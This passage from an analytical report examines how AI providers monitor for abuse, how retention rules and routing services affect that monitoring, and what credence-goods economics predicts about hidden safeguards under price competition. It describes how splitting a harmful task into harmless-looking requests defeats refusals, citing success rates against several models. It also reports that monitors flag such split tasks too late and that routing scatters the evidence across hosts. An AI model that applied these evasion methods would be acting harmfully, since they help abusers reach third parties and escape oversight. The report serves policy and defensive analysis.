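Developers can escape part of that trade-off by spending more. Sharma and colleagues' filters caught more jailbreaks at a fixed rate of false alarms when trained on more data, and adding a detailed list of permitted subjects reduced wrongful refusals. The audit doesn't measure this spending. Qwen's good results could have come from an expensive set of training examples or a cheap, well-chosen one, and we can't tell which from a correlation between two kinds of error.

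## Who watches for abuse of low-cost models?

Only a company that runs a model, or passes requests on to it, can watch for abuse by its users. For a closed model, that is usually the developer or a large cloud company. An open-weight model may be available from dozens of hosts, and nobody watches a person who runs it on a private server. The big American providers publish a fair amount about how they monitor customers, but there is little public evidence of how well anyone's monitoring works.

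### From sign-up to ban

Monitoring begins when a customer opens an account. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services and found that all four tie requests to an authenticated account. This falls short of the "know your customer" checks that banks make. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data, but only in certain circumstances.

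Identity checks also have limits. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but users there get around the block with VPNs, which hide a user's location. A criminal can also steal the login of a business customer who would pass any identity check. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives stolen logins as one reason to monitor traffic for abnormal behavior.

The provider keeps a log of prompts and answers, often with the results of its filters. Software searches the log for signs of abuse, and staff investigate suspicious accounts and restrict or ban the abusers. OpenAI lets users appeal. Some leads come from outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), its investigation of a scam network in Cambodia began with a tip from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

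OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows that investigations can catch abuse that refusals can't. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that had asked for short comments and comic strips about data centers raising electricity bills. A model that refused such ordinary requests would be of little use for discussing energy policy. But the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of Americans from many backgrounds. They also uploaded work reports about building fake accounts that social media companies wouldn't detect.

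OpenAI had an interest in publicizing this case because the campaign attacked the data centers its business depends on. OpenAI found almost no sign that real people had engaged with the posts. The case is good evidence that investigators can recognize abuse from an account's history, but weak evidence that the ban prevented much harm.

### Harm that no single request reveals

Users can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites people who used AI to get remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants might.

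Brown and colleagues wrote 50 dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained models usually refused. They compared asking each question directly, using a jailbreak, and splitting the question into harmless-looking parts.

| Model | Correct answers, asked directly | With the best jailbreak | With the question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
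| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other three models, but it still helped with about half of the questions once they were split into pieces. Some of the correct answers came from guessing, since the questions were multiple-choice, but guessing can't explain the gap between the columns for GPT-5. Better refusal training would probably not close that gap without also blocking many students and scientists.

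Brown and colleagues suggest that providers record each user's requests and judge them together. They found this promising, but it requires a stable account, and an abuser can open several.

Detecting the pattern in time is harder than detecting it at all. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring setups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. In some transcripts, the user had split a harmful task into three to 13 requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on these by the usual measure, with a 95% chance of rating a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

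Pramod and colleagues then counted only warnings that came from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it completed the user's goal. In one transcript, the agent committed to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mailed the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a first warning at message 71 would be too late. By this stricter measure, every monitor did poorly on split-up tasks. After a late warning, the provider can still ban the user before the next attempt, but can't get the stolen data back.

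False alarms are the other difficulty. Pramod and colleagues allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is far too many for a large service, because abuse is rare. The share of flagged accounts that are really abusive is

(*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of all accounts that are abusive, *c* is the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Suppose one account in 10,000 is abusive and the monitor catches 90% of them. With a false alarm rate of 10%, fewer than one flagged account in 1,000 is abusive. At 0.05%, the figure is about 15%. Staff have to sort out the rest, which is costly for a cheap provider.

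### What the providers document

A provider can see patterns across many requests only if it keeps the requests, so how long it keeps them matters. OpenAI publishes its rules for developers, Ansari collected Google's retention periods in May 2026, and a 2025 version of Google Cloud's documentation lists the exemptions.

| Provider | How long it keeps content for abuse monitoring | Customers who can avoid this |
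|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days by default | Those OpenAI approves for reduced or zero retention |
| Anthropic's Fable models | 30 days | Eligible businesses, temporarily, for internal use |
| Google's Vertex AI | 90 days, or 60 for some advanced models | Those that pay by invoice or get an opt-out (2025 rules) |

The exemptions mostly suit businesses, so paying for an expensive model doesn't always mean more monitoring. But OpenAI still automatically checks exempt customers' individual requests, and it can withdraw the exemption if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

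Many business customers want less monitoring. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days because it thought checking each request separately was not enough against the most sophisticated misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements and applied to the models on other companies' platforms. Microsoft and other companies restricted their staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

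OpenAI then offered an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's approach in August. OpenAI's software looks for misuse across related requests, but the content stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys only the customer holds. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its staff receive only a limited signal about the type of activity. This should work well when the abuser is a rogue employee or someone with a stolen login, because the customer will want to investigate, but if the customer is the abuser, OpenAI has to act on the signal alone.

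Anthropic relented in September, but less than CX Today's headline suggests. According to Anthropic's help page, the standard policy remains, but eligible businesses can use zero retention until a system similar to OpenAI's is ready. The dispute was about privacy and had no obvious connection to price. But it shows that monitoring can reduce a provider's sales as well as take up staff time, so a host that keeps no records could advertise that as an advantage.

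Documents about monitoring also contain little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. These figures are old and may not reflect current practice.

Ansari's survey covered only American companies, so it can't show whether DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba monitor their customers less. A lack of public threat reports wouldn't show that either, since a company can ban abusers without telling anyone.

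Chinese law requires some monitoring. Rules on AI-generated content that took effect in January 2023 require providers to verify their users' real identities. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a provider that discovers a user breaking the law to act against the user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

These duties overlap with abuse monitoring but have different aims. The Interim Measures also ban content that the government considers a threat to state power or social stability, so a company could become very good at detecting political dissent while remaining bad at detecting someone building malware. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they may not cover abuse by foreign customers who use a Chinese company's API.

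### One model through four channels

Anthropic could impose its retention rule on other companies' platforms because nobody can run Fable without Anthropic's permission. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that control. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, shows how the ability to monitor for abuse moves from one company to another.

| How someone uses Kimi K3 | Who could monitor them | What the monitor could see |
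|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot | The customer's whole history with Moonshot |
| A third-party host, such as Together AI | The host | The customer's history with that host only |
| A routing service, such as OpenRouter | The router and each host it uses | The router can see the account; each host sees only the requests it receives |
| A private server | The server's owner | Everything, but the owner may be the abuser |

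Third-party hosts make it easier to escape a ban, because an abuser whom Moonshot bans can keep using the same model through another company. Popular models have many hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 providers on a Chinese routing service in late 2025, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model.

Li and colleagues note that safety features can differ between hosts, but they measured only commercial features, such as speed, reliability and the length of text a host accepts. List prices varied less than most of these. The researchers work for the company that runs the routing service, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. They calculated that routing could cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with buying it directly from the developer. Their formula for choosing a host includes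 the risks of delays, errors and billing problems but not the risk of misuse, so a router that used it would not favor a host for monitoring its customers.

Routing can also scatter the evidence of abuse across hosts. Suppose someone splits a harmful task into seven requests, and a router sends each to one of five hosts at random. The chance that a single host receives all seven is (1/5)^6, or about one in 15,600. Even that host may not be able to connect them unless the router passes along a customer identifier. If the router keeps the prompts, it is the company best placed to see the pattern.

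OpenRouter appears to keep prompts only when customers opt in, according to ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reports that OpenRouter's terms bind users to the rules of the company whose model they use, and that OpenRouter may close accounts and contact the police over child sexual abuse material. These summaries describe what OpenRouter may do but don't include how often it checks for abuse.

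Monitoring effectively ends when a model runs on a private server. The model's license may still forbid harmful uses. A longer paper also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers of open-weight models increasingly include such restrictions, but a developer can't see whether people running the model on their own servers follow them.

The size of the largest models limits private use somewhat. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at four bits each its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent hardware from a cloud company, which would know who was paying and how much computing they used but wouldn't normally read their prompts. Smaller models don't require rented hardware, so people can run them without a cloud company knowing.

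Serious abusers may therefore leave monitored services. OpenAI has reported that China's covert online operations emphasize running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. Yet the operators in its June report used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't determine why. Some abusers evidently keep using services that can ban them even when they could use unmonitored models.

### The same requests at different hosts

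The most direct way to compare hosts is to send them all the same harmful requests. Few public tests do this, and the closest one has serious flaws. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service and through Together. Through Moonshot, the model refused 98% of harmful requests and 70% of harmless ones that sound dangerous. Through Together, it refused 86.5% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones. Agarwal attributes the difference to a filter at Moonshot, because its service returned an empty answer instead of a written refusal to most of the harmless requests.

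This is plausible, but the audit can't establish it. Agarwal changed the reasoning setting along with the host, leaving it on at Moonshot and off at Together. A reasoning model can return an empty answer if it runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. The requests to Moonshot also went through another company, OpenRouter, which could have interfered. Agarwal published the audit independently, its limitations section is empty, and an appendix gives refusal figures that are hard to reconcile with those in the text. The audit is best treated as a reason to run a proper test.

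*Code as a Weapon* (2026) provides a cleaner example, which its researchers found by accident while using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to classify malicious coding requests through a free service on OpenRouter. The service rejected 123 of the requests with a content-policy error before they reached the model, although harmless requests from the same account worked normally. The researchers concluded that the host, OpenInference, or the connection to it had a filter, so a free service can have a system-level safeguard.

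If Agarwal is right about Moonshot, both examples contradict the idea that cheap access means unfiltered access. But they cover only three hosts, and both are about filters.

### Why refusal tests can't measure monitoring

Refusal tests show almost nothing about monitoring. They measure how a model responds within seconds. An investigation may take days and end in a ban, which wouldn't appear in the model's answers. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers, no outside host was monitoring their use.

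During an audit, Agarwal sent OpenAI a large number of biology questions from a safety benchmark on August 6 and more biology material on August 8. Agarwal found almost no sign that OpenAI had blocked anything at the time, but on August 8 OpenAI revoked the account's access key for prohibited biological use. A refusal test would have recorded an almost complete failure to stop the requests, even though OpenAI's monitoring detected them within about two days. The revocation was also a false alarm, because the account belonged to a safety researcher.

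Published threat reports are better evidence, but they include only the abuse that a company found and chose to describe. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Nobody can tell whether that is a good record without knowing how many it missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also points out that some abusers use several companies' models at different stages of their work. Even a careful provider may therefore see only part of an operation.

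To test a host's monitoring properly, researchers would need to run accounts that imitate abusers for several weeks, with the host's consent but without its investigators' knowledge. They could then measure how many of these accounts the host caught, how long it took, and how many innocent customers it banned. Without such results, it is hard to distinguish a low-cost host that quietly bans abusers every day from one that never checks.

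## What does economic theory predict when buyers cannot see safeguards?

If buyers can't tell whether an AI provider has safeguards, a provider can leave them out and charge less without losing customers. Standard economic theory therefore predicts that price competition will lead providers to drop safeguards. Letting buyers see the safeguards would solve this only if buyers were willing to pay for them, and many may not be, because safeguards against misuse mostly protect other people. Reputation, corporate customers with strict requirements, legal liability and large sales volumes all give providers reasons to keep safeguards.

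### Qualities that buyers can't judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted products by when buyers learn how good they are. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after the purchase. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, because the patient can't tell whether it was diseased.

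An AI service has qualities of all three kinds. Customers can look up the price before buying, and they soon find out how well the model writes code. They almost never find out how it would respond to a skilled jailbreak, or whether the host bans criminals.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists use the term "credence goods" for two different situations. In one, a driver with a broken car doesn't know which repair it needs but can tell afterward whether it runs. In the other, a shopper who wants dolphin-friendly tuna knows what to ask for but can't tell from eating it whether the label was true. Safeguards against misuse are more like the tuna. Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer (2025), in *Contesting fake news*, call such products label credence goods.

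The theory doesn't fit this market perfectly. Customers can type in a few harmful requests and see what happens, and professional testers can measure resistance to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, though they cannot measure monitoring. The theory also assumes that the seller knows the true quality, but DeepSeek may not have known that a jailbreak written for V3.2 would work on V4 Pro.

Honest customers do notice the drawbacks of safeguards, such as wrongful refusals, delays and a higher price. These are search and experience qualities, so competition rewards a provider for reducing them, whether it builds a more accurate filter or switches the filter off.

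### The lemons argument

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Owners of used cars know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the average car is worse, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw, until in the extreme case nobody trades.

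Suppose that serving a model costs a host $3.00 per million tokens and safeguards add $0.30. Buyers would pay $0.50 more for a service with safeguards if they could recognize one. A host could then charge $3.40 for the safer service, make a $0.10 profit, and leave buyers $0.10 better off than if they had bought the unprotected service at cost.

Suppose buyers can't tell which hosts have safeguards. A host that has them must charge at least $3.30 to cover its costs. A rival without them can promise the same safeguards, charge $3.10 and still make a profit, so it gets the customers.

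Buyers who expect some cheating will pay only for the average. If a share *s* of hosts have safeguards, the most that buyers will add to the price is

*s* × $0.50

which covers the $0.30 cost only if at least 60% of hosts are honest. Even then, a host that drops its safeguards saves $0.30 and can go on charging the same price. The honest share therefore shrinks from any starting point, and competition brings the price down to $3.00. Buyers lose $0.20 per million tokens, the difference between what the safeguards were worth to them and what they cost.

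Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" treats the quality of used cars as fixed before sale, whereas hosts of AI models can choose their safeguards. When buyers cannot see those safeguards, theory predicts that hosts will stop providing them, but the market need not collapse, because people still want the model.

Competition keeps AI hosts from profiting much by cutting safeguards that buyers cannot see. *Asymmetric Information*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an insect repellent that is too weak to work but that buyers believe is effective. Competition pushes its price down to cost, so sellers make no profit from the deception, and buyers waste their money. Thin profits at a cheap AI host are therefore no evidence that it has kept its safeguards.

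### When outsiders get the benefit

Now suppose buyers can see the safeguards but value them at only $0.10, while people outside the sale gain $1.00, perhaps because they receive fewer phishing emails. The safeguards are worth $1.10 in total and cost $0.30. But a buyer who chooses the safer host pays $0.30 more for something worth $0.10 to them, so the safeguards go unsold. Economists call an effect on people outside the sale an externality.

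| Per million tokens | Buyers can't see the safeguards | Outsiders get most of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Value to buyers | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Value to outsiders | $0 | $1.00 |
| Cost of safeguards | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Net benefit lost without them | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Would a reliable label be enough? | Yes | No |

A trustworthy label would fix the information problem because buyers already want what it certifies. Fixing the externality would take a rule, a subsidy, or a charge on hosts without safeguards. In the example, any charge above $0.20 per million tokens would be enough, because buyers already cover $0.10 of the $0.30 cost.

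Real safeguards involve both problems, in different proportions:

| Safeguard | Who mainly benefits | What an ordinary buyer can see | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to agent hijacking | The buyer | Little, unless an attack succeeds and the buyer notices | Information |
| Refusal training and filters against misuse | Outsiders | Refusals of plain requests, and wrongful refusals | Externality |
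| Abuse monitoring | Outsiders, and buyers whose logins are stolen | Almost nothing | Both |

The second row has exceptions. A company that offers the public a chatbot will want it to refuse abusive requests, because the company would be embarrassed if it complied.

Some buyers would pay to avoid safeguards, including novelists and security researchers tired of wrongful refusals, as well as criminals. A buyer who values a service without safeguards at $0.20 more than one with them would leave the careful host even if its safeguards cost nothing. Only a charge of more than $0.50 would change that buyer's mind. A public safety ranking would help such buyers find hosts without safeguards.

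The case for relying on buyers' choices is weaker if people who want to misuse a model can move to hosts without filters. A filter against misuse is useful mainly when somebody tries to misuse the model. If all of those people leave, the careful host's remaining customers pay for a filter that rarely has anything to block. The amount of harm may then depend less on the average provider than on the least careful one whose model is good enough for the abusers' purposes. Some abusers do stay with providers that have safeguards, as OpenAI's bans of ChatGPT accounts show.

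### When hidden quality doesn't matter

Markets for credence goods don't always fail. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) worked out when sellers would treat customers honestly. In their model, each customer has a minor or a major problem, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment fixes the minor problem, and an expensive one fixes both. The seller can cheat by undertreating, overtreating, or charging for the expensive treatment and providing the cheap one.

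Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that the market prevents all of this at no cost under three conditions:

- Customers are alike in how much they value a solution and in how likely they are to have the major problem.
- A customer who has received a diagnosis stays with that seller for the treatment.
- Either the seller must provide a treatment that is good enough (liability), or the customer can observe and prove which treatment the seller provided (verifiability).

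With verifiability alone, prices do the work. Customers trust only a seller who earns the same markup on both treatments:

expensive price − expensive cost = cheap price − cheap cost

A host that advises companies on whether they need its stricter filter has no reason to give bad advice if it earns the same profit either way. For example, if the service costs the host $3.30 with the filter and $3.00 without, and it charges $3.50 and $3.20, it earns $0.20 on each. If it charged $3.80 for the filtered version, it would earn $0.50 on that version and recommend the filter to everyone.

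AI safeguards meet these conditions poorly. Buyers differ in what they want, with some preferring more refusals and others fewer. They can also verify safeguards only in part, because they can check that a filter is running but not that anyone investigates abuse. And the theorem covers only harm to the customer, so outsiders would be no better protected even if every condition held.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory with 936 people, who played sellers and buyers for money. In some groups, each buyer was matched with one seller, and in others, buyers could choose among several. The table gives the results for anonymous sellers. Undertreatment is the share of trades with a major problem in which the seller provided the cheap treatment. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

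| Rule | Price paid: one seller / competing sellers | Undertreatment: one / competing | Efficiency: one / competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.08 / 5.35 | 53% / 73% | 18% / 13% |
| Verifiability | 6.44 / 5.19 | 60% / 53% | 16% / 34% |
| Liability | 7.77 / 5.42 | Ruled out | 84% / 92% |
| Both | 7.46 / 5.44 | Ruled out | 81% / 88% |

Competition cut prices by about a fifth to a third, but it neither stopped the cheating nor clearly caused it. Sellers without competitors undertreated 53% of these buyers. With competition the rate was 73%, but the increase was not statistically significant. If AI hosts behave in the same way, weak safeguards could be common even in an expensive market, and higher prices wouldn't fix them.

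Liability had by far the largest effect. In theory, verifiability should have worked equally well, but it had little effect on its own, partly because sellers rarely charged equal markups. It worked better when buyers could also choose among sellers and recognize those they had dealt with before, and undertreatment then fell to 36%.

These buyers found out when a seller had undertreated them, but a customer whose AI provider has no abuse monitoring gets no such signal. Without liability or competition, 57% of the buyers traded again after receiving sufficient treatment, and only 32% did after being undertreated.

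Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a similar market with language models as some of the sellers. Liability again raised efficiency, but verifiability didn't. When human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal, many chose one that put everyone's gains ahead of their own profit. When buyers could see the goal, they chose those sellers in large numbers and efficiency rose sharply. The improvement disappeared when the goal was hidden. This suggests that information can be powerful, but these buyers were choosing how sellers would treat them rather than strangers.

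Better information can also help buyers less when sellers respond to it. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) shows that a single seller who sets the price can capture the benefit of closer monitoring by charging more. In the model of Rehsmann and colleagues, two rival firms can each release information that makes a public quality ranking more or less clear. If buyers have fairly similar tastes, both firms prefer a clear ranking, because one can then compete on quality and the other on low prices, instead of both competing on price alone. If tastes differ enough, the lower-quality firm gains by making the ranking less clear. AI customers differ a great deal in how much safety they want, so a provider with weak safeguards may have reason to dispute safety tests.

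### A market in which business customers pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) gives the most detailed case that profit alone can lead companies to invest in safety. It considers one AI provider whose model several competing companies use in their own products. Travel agencies, for example, might use the model for a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice.

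The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each company over the access fee. Next, each company decides how much extra training to do itself, and finally how much to sell. If company *i* sells *q*ᵢ to each consumer, its price is

*p*ᵢ = 1 − *q*ᵢ − *γ* × (the total that its rivals sell to each consumer)

where *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the companies' products are. Its cost for each unit, before the access fee, is

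*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the provider's number of safety training examples (counted so that 1 means no extra training), and *k* is the company's own number. The exponent *ρ*, also between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's examples suit the company's product less well. The term *b* is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, *β* sets how quickly training reduces that cost, and *a* covers all other costs.

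The companies that buy the model bear the whole cost of accidents. A safer model saves them money, so they will pay more for it. The provider's share of that saving depends on its bargaining power.

The companies' target level of safety is

*k*ₘ = (*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

where *λ* is what a company pays for each example and *A* is how much profit it loses when its costs rise. With *m* companies, *M* consumers and a computing cost of *w* per unit,

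*A* = 2*M*(1 − *a* − *w*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / ((2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1))²)

The main results follow from this target:

| Question | Result | In words |
|---|---|---|
| How much do the companies invest? | *k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*) | They add whatever the provider's training lacks to reach their target |
| How much does the provider invest? | *n* = max(1, min(*n*ₛ, *n*_b)) | It stops when its share of the benefit no longer covers the cost |
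| How much safety results? | max(*k*ₘ, *n*_b^*ρ*, 1) | The companies' target, unless the provider goes beyond it |
| What would maximize the industry's profit? | A smaller *A* for the companies, and the whole saving instead of a share for the provider | The companies invest too much, and the provider may invest too little |
| What does a minimum of *k*₀ for the finished product do? | *k* = max(0, *k*₀ − *n*^*ρ*) if *k*₀ > *k*ₘ | It raises safety if it exceeds the target |
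| What does a minimum of *n*₀ for the provider do? | *n* = max(*n*₀, min(*n*ₛ, *n*_b)) | It never lowers the total, but may not raise it |

The two limits on the provider's investment are

*n*ₛ = (*m* × *σ* × *ρ* × *λ* / *λ*ₚ)^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

*n*_b = (*m* × *σ* × *ρ* × *β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*ₚ)^(1/(1 + *ρβ*))

where *λ*ₚ is the provider's cost per example and *σ* is its share of each company's gain. Up to the companies' target, the provider's training only saves them the cost of doing their own, which gives *n*ₛ. Beyond the target it prevents further accidents, which gives *n*_b. Both limits rise with *m*, because one round of training benefits every customer.

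The last row of the table matters for regulation because a minimum standard for the provider adds nothing to the total until *n*₀^*ρ* exceeds both the companies' target and what the provider would have done anyway. Below that level, the companies do less themselves. A strict standard can also make the business unprofitable.

Competition leads each company to invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit, because a company with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals. But when more companies share the same market, each sells less and so gains less from lowering its costs. With *γ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, for example, going from two companies to ten cuts the target by about a third, though it is still twice the level that would maximize the industry's profit. More competition can therefore reduce safety, unless there are so many customers that the provider takes over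 most of the work.

In an informal extension of the model, Tsoy argues that competition between AI providers lowers the access fee but leaves investment in safety unchanged. The fee falls because a rival provider, or a free open-weight model, gives the companies buying access a better alternative. Investment stays the same because the provider still earns more for each improvement in safety. If that is right, price cuts and strong safeguards can coexist. The result holds only if customers find it somewhat difficult to switch, because otherwise providers will compete until none makes a profit. It also doesn't extend to companies that actually use the open-weight model, which usually end up with less safety because no provider is training it further for them.

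This optimistic result depends on several assumptions that don't fit safeguards against misuse well. One is that the companies know how much safety training the provider has done when they bargain over the fee. If they couldn't observe this, they would pay the same fee however much it had done, and, as in the lemons problem, the provider would have no reason to spend anything on it.

The companies also pay for the accidents. If a criminal uses the chatbot to write phishing emails and only strangers suffer, *b* is zero for that kind of harm. The target *k*ₘ is then also zero, and nobody invests. In an extension of the model, making the provider liable doesn't automatically change this. If the law only divides existing liability differently, the provider raises its fee and safety stays the same. New liability increases the incentive to prevent accidents, but it also reduces profits and therefore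 the amount sold, so it can lower investment if training can't prevent most of the harm.

Finally, Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, so no customers in the model prefer fewer refusals. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The model therefore explains well why a bank might pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers or give them bad advice, but it gives little reason to expect a low-cost host to pay for protection against bioweapons.

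### Reputation, corporate buyers, liability and scale

A host with a reputation to lose may keep its safeguards even if buyers can't see them. If it sells *Q* million tokens a year, dropping the safeguards in the earlier example saves $0.30 × *Q*. This is a bad bargain if

*d* × *R* > $0.30 × *Q*

where *d* is the chance that the public finds out within a year and *R* is what the scandal would cost. A host that sells 10 trillion tokens would save $3 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, the scandal would have to cost more than $60 million to deter it, almost two years' revenue at $3.30 per million tokens. With a 50% chance, $6 million would be enough. Reputation therefore works best for well-known companies that outsiders test often. An obscure host of an open-weight model may have little to fear, especially if the press blames the developer.

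Large corporate customers can inspect safeguards that ordinary buyers can't. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI can afford a $20,000 security test, and it can refuse to sign a contract without one. Such tests should improve protection against agent hijacking, where the customer is the victim. They are less likely to improve monitoring for misuse, which some companies have resisted because they don't want a provider to keep their data.

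A provider could also promise to pay if its safeguards fail, which a careless provider couldn't afford to do. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, a working paper on expert services that use AI, sets out when such a promise is credible. If a failure costs the customer *v*, and the customer can prove a share *θ* of failures, the promised payment *L* must satisfy

*v* / *θ* ≤ *L* ≤ the smaller of the provider's available assets and *m* × *v*

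where *m* (here not the number of companies) is the largest multiple of the actual loss that courts will enforce. If customers can prove 85% of failures, the provider has to promise at least 1.18 times the loss. If they can prove only 51%, it has to promise almost twice the loss. Bauer puts *m* at about 1 in the United States, so such a promise can fully compensate customers there only if they can prove practically every failure. Small hosts may also lack the money, and some insurers have excluded generative AI from their policies since January 2026. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, chose these values for illustration and didn't estimate them from data.

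These contracts protect customers but not third parties. Liability can correct the externality only if the people harmed can claim compensation from the provider, and they would have to show which provider's model the attacker used.

Economies of scale favor safeguards more reliably, because a large seller spreads fixed costs over more customers. In Tsoy's model, if *β* = 1, companies double their safety target when the market is four times as large. Price competition could therefore strengthen safeguards if it attracts many new customers or leaves only a few large sellers. It will probably weaken safeguards if it instead divides the same customers among dozens of small hosts.

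### Predictions that data could test

The two sides of the argument disagree about what happens when prices fall:

| What to observe | If price competition weakens hidden safeguards | If reputation, corporate buyers and scale protect them |
|---|---|---|
| A host that cuts its price | Its filters and monitoring weaken compared with its rivals' | They stay the same, or improve as sales grow |
| Hosts of the same open-weight model | The cheapest have the weakest filters | The largest and best known have the strongest, whatever they charge |
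| Different safeguards at one provider | Those that testers can't measure weaken first | Those that protect corporate customers are the strongest |
| A provider caught without safeguards | Few customers leave, and little changes | Many leave, and the provider pays for better safeguards |

A credible public test would help separate the information problem from the externality. If customers switch to safer providers at higher prices once the results appear, they wanted safeguards but couldn't identify them. If they read the results and stay with the cheapest provider, better information won't be enough. The answer could easily differ by safeguard, with customers paying for resistance to hijacking but not for monitoring of other people's accounts.

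All of these tests require measuring the safeguards themselves. Spending is a poor substitute because filters have become so much cheaper that a provider can spend less and be just as well protected.

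## Has price competition lowered spending on safeguards in practice?

There is little sign that price competition has weakened safeguards at the leading American developers, which added filters and monitoring while the price of a given capability fell. Low-cost developers publish too little about safety for outsiders to know whether they spend less on safeguards than before. There is clearer evidence that other kinds of competition have affected safeguards. Anthropic dropped a safety pledge for fear of falling behind its rivals, and it made its filters interrupt customers less often after customers complained.

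No public record shows what any developer spends on safeguards each year. A fall in spending wouldn't prove much anyway, since Anthropic's filters became far cheaper to run as they improved. The best available test is to compare dated price changes with what developers did about safety at the time.

### Prices and safeguards since 2024

The price war began in China. In May 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, priced its best model at about $0.11 per million tokens, which it said was 99% below the industry average. Within days, Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97%, and hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses (Lim 2024, *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*). When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI*.

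American providers made their big price cuts in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists them by date. The table shows some of them, with output prices per million tokens, alongside changes in safeguards.

| Date | Price | Safeguards around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | | Anthropic, then OpenAI, begin deploying several layers of defenses |
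| June 2026 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 at $50 | It starts keeping Fable users' prompts and answers for 30 days |
| July 24, 2026 | Anthropic launches Opus 5 at $25 | Same weapons protections as the older Opus 4.8, but no 30-day rule |
| July 30, 2026 | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 | No change known |
| September 1, 2026 | Fable 5.1 stays at $50, but repeated input costs 75% less | Filters interrupt users less often |
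| September 22, 2026 | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 at $20 | New safeguards for cybersecurity and biology |

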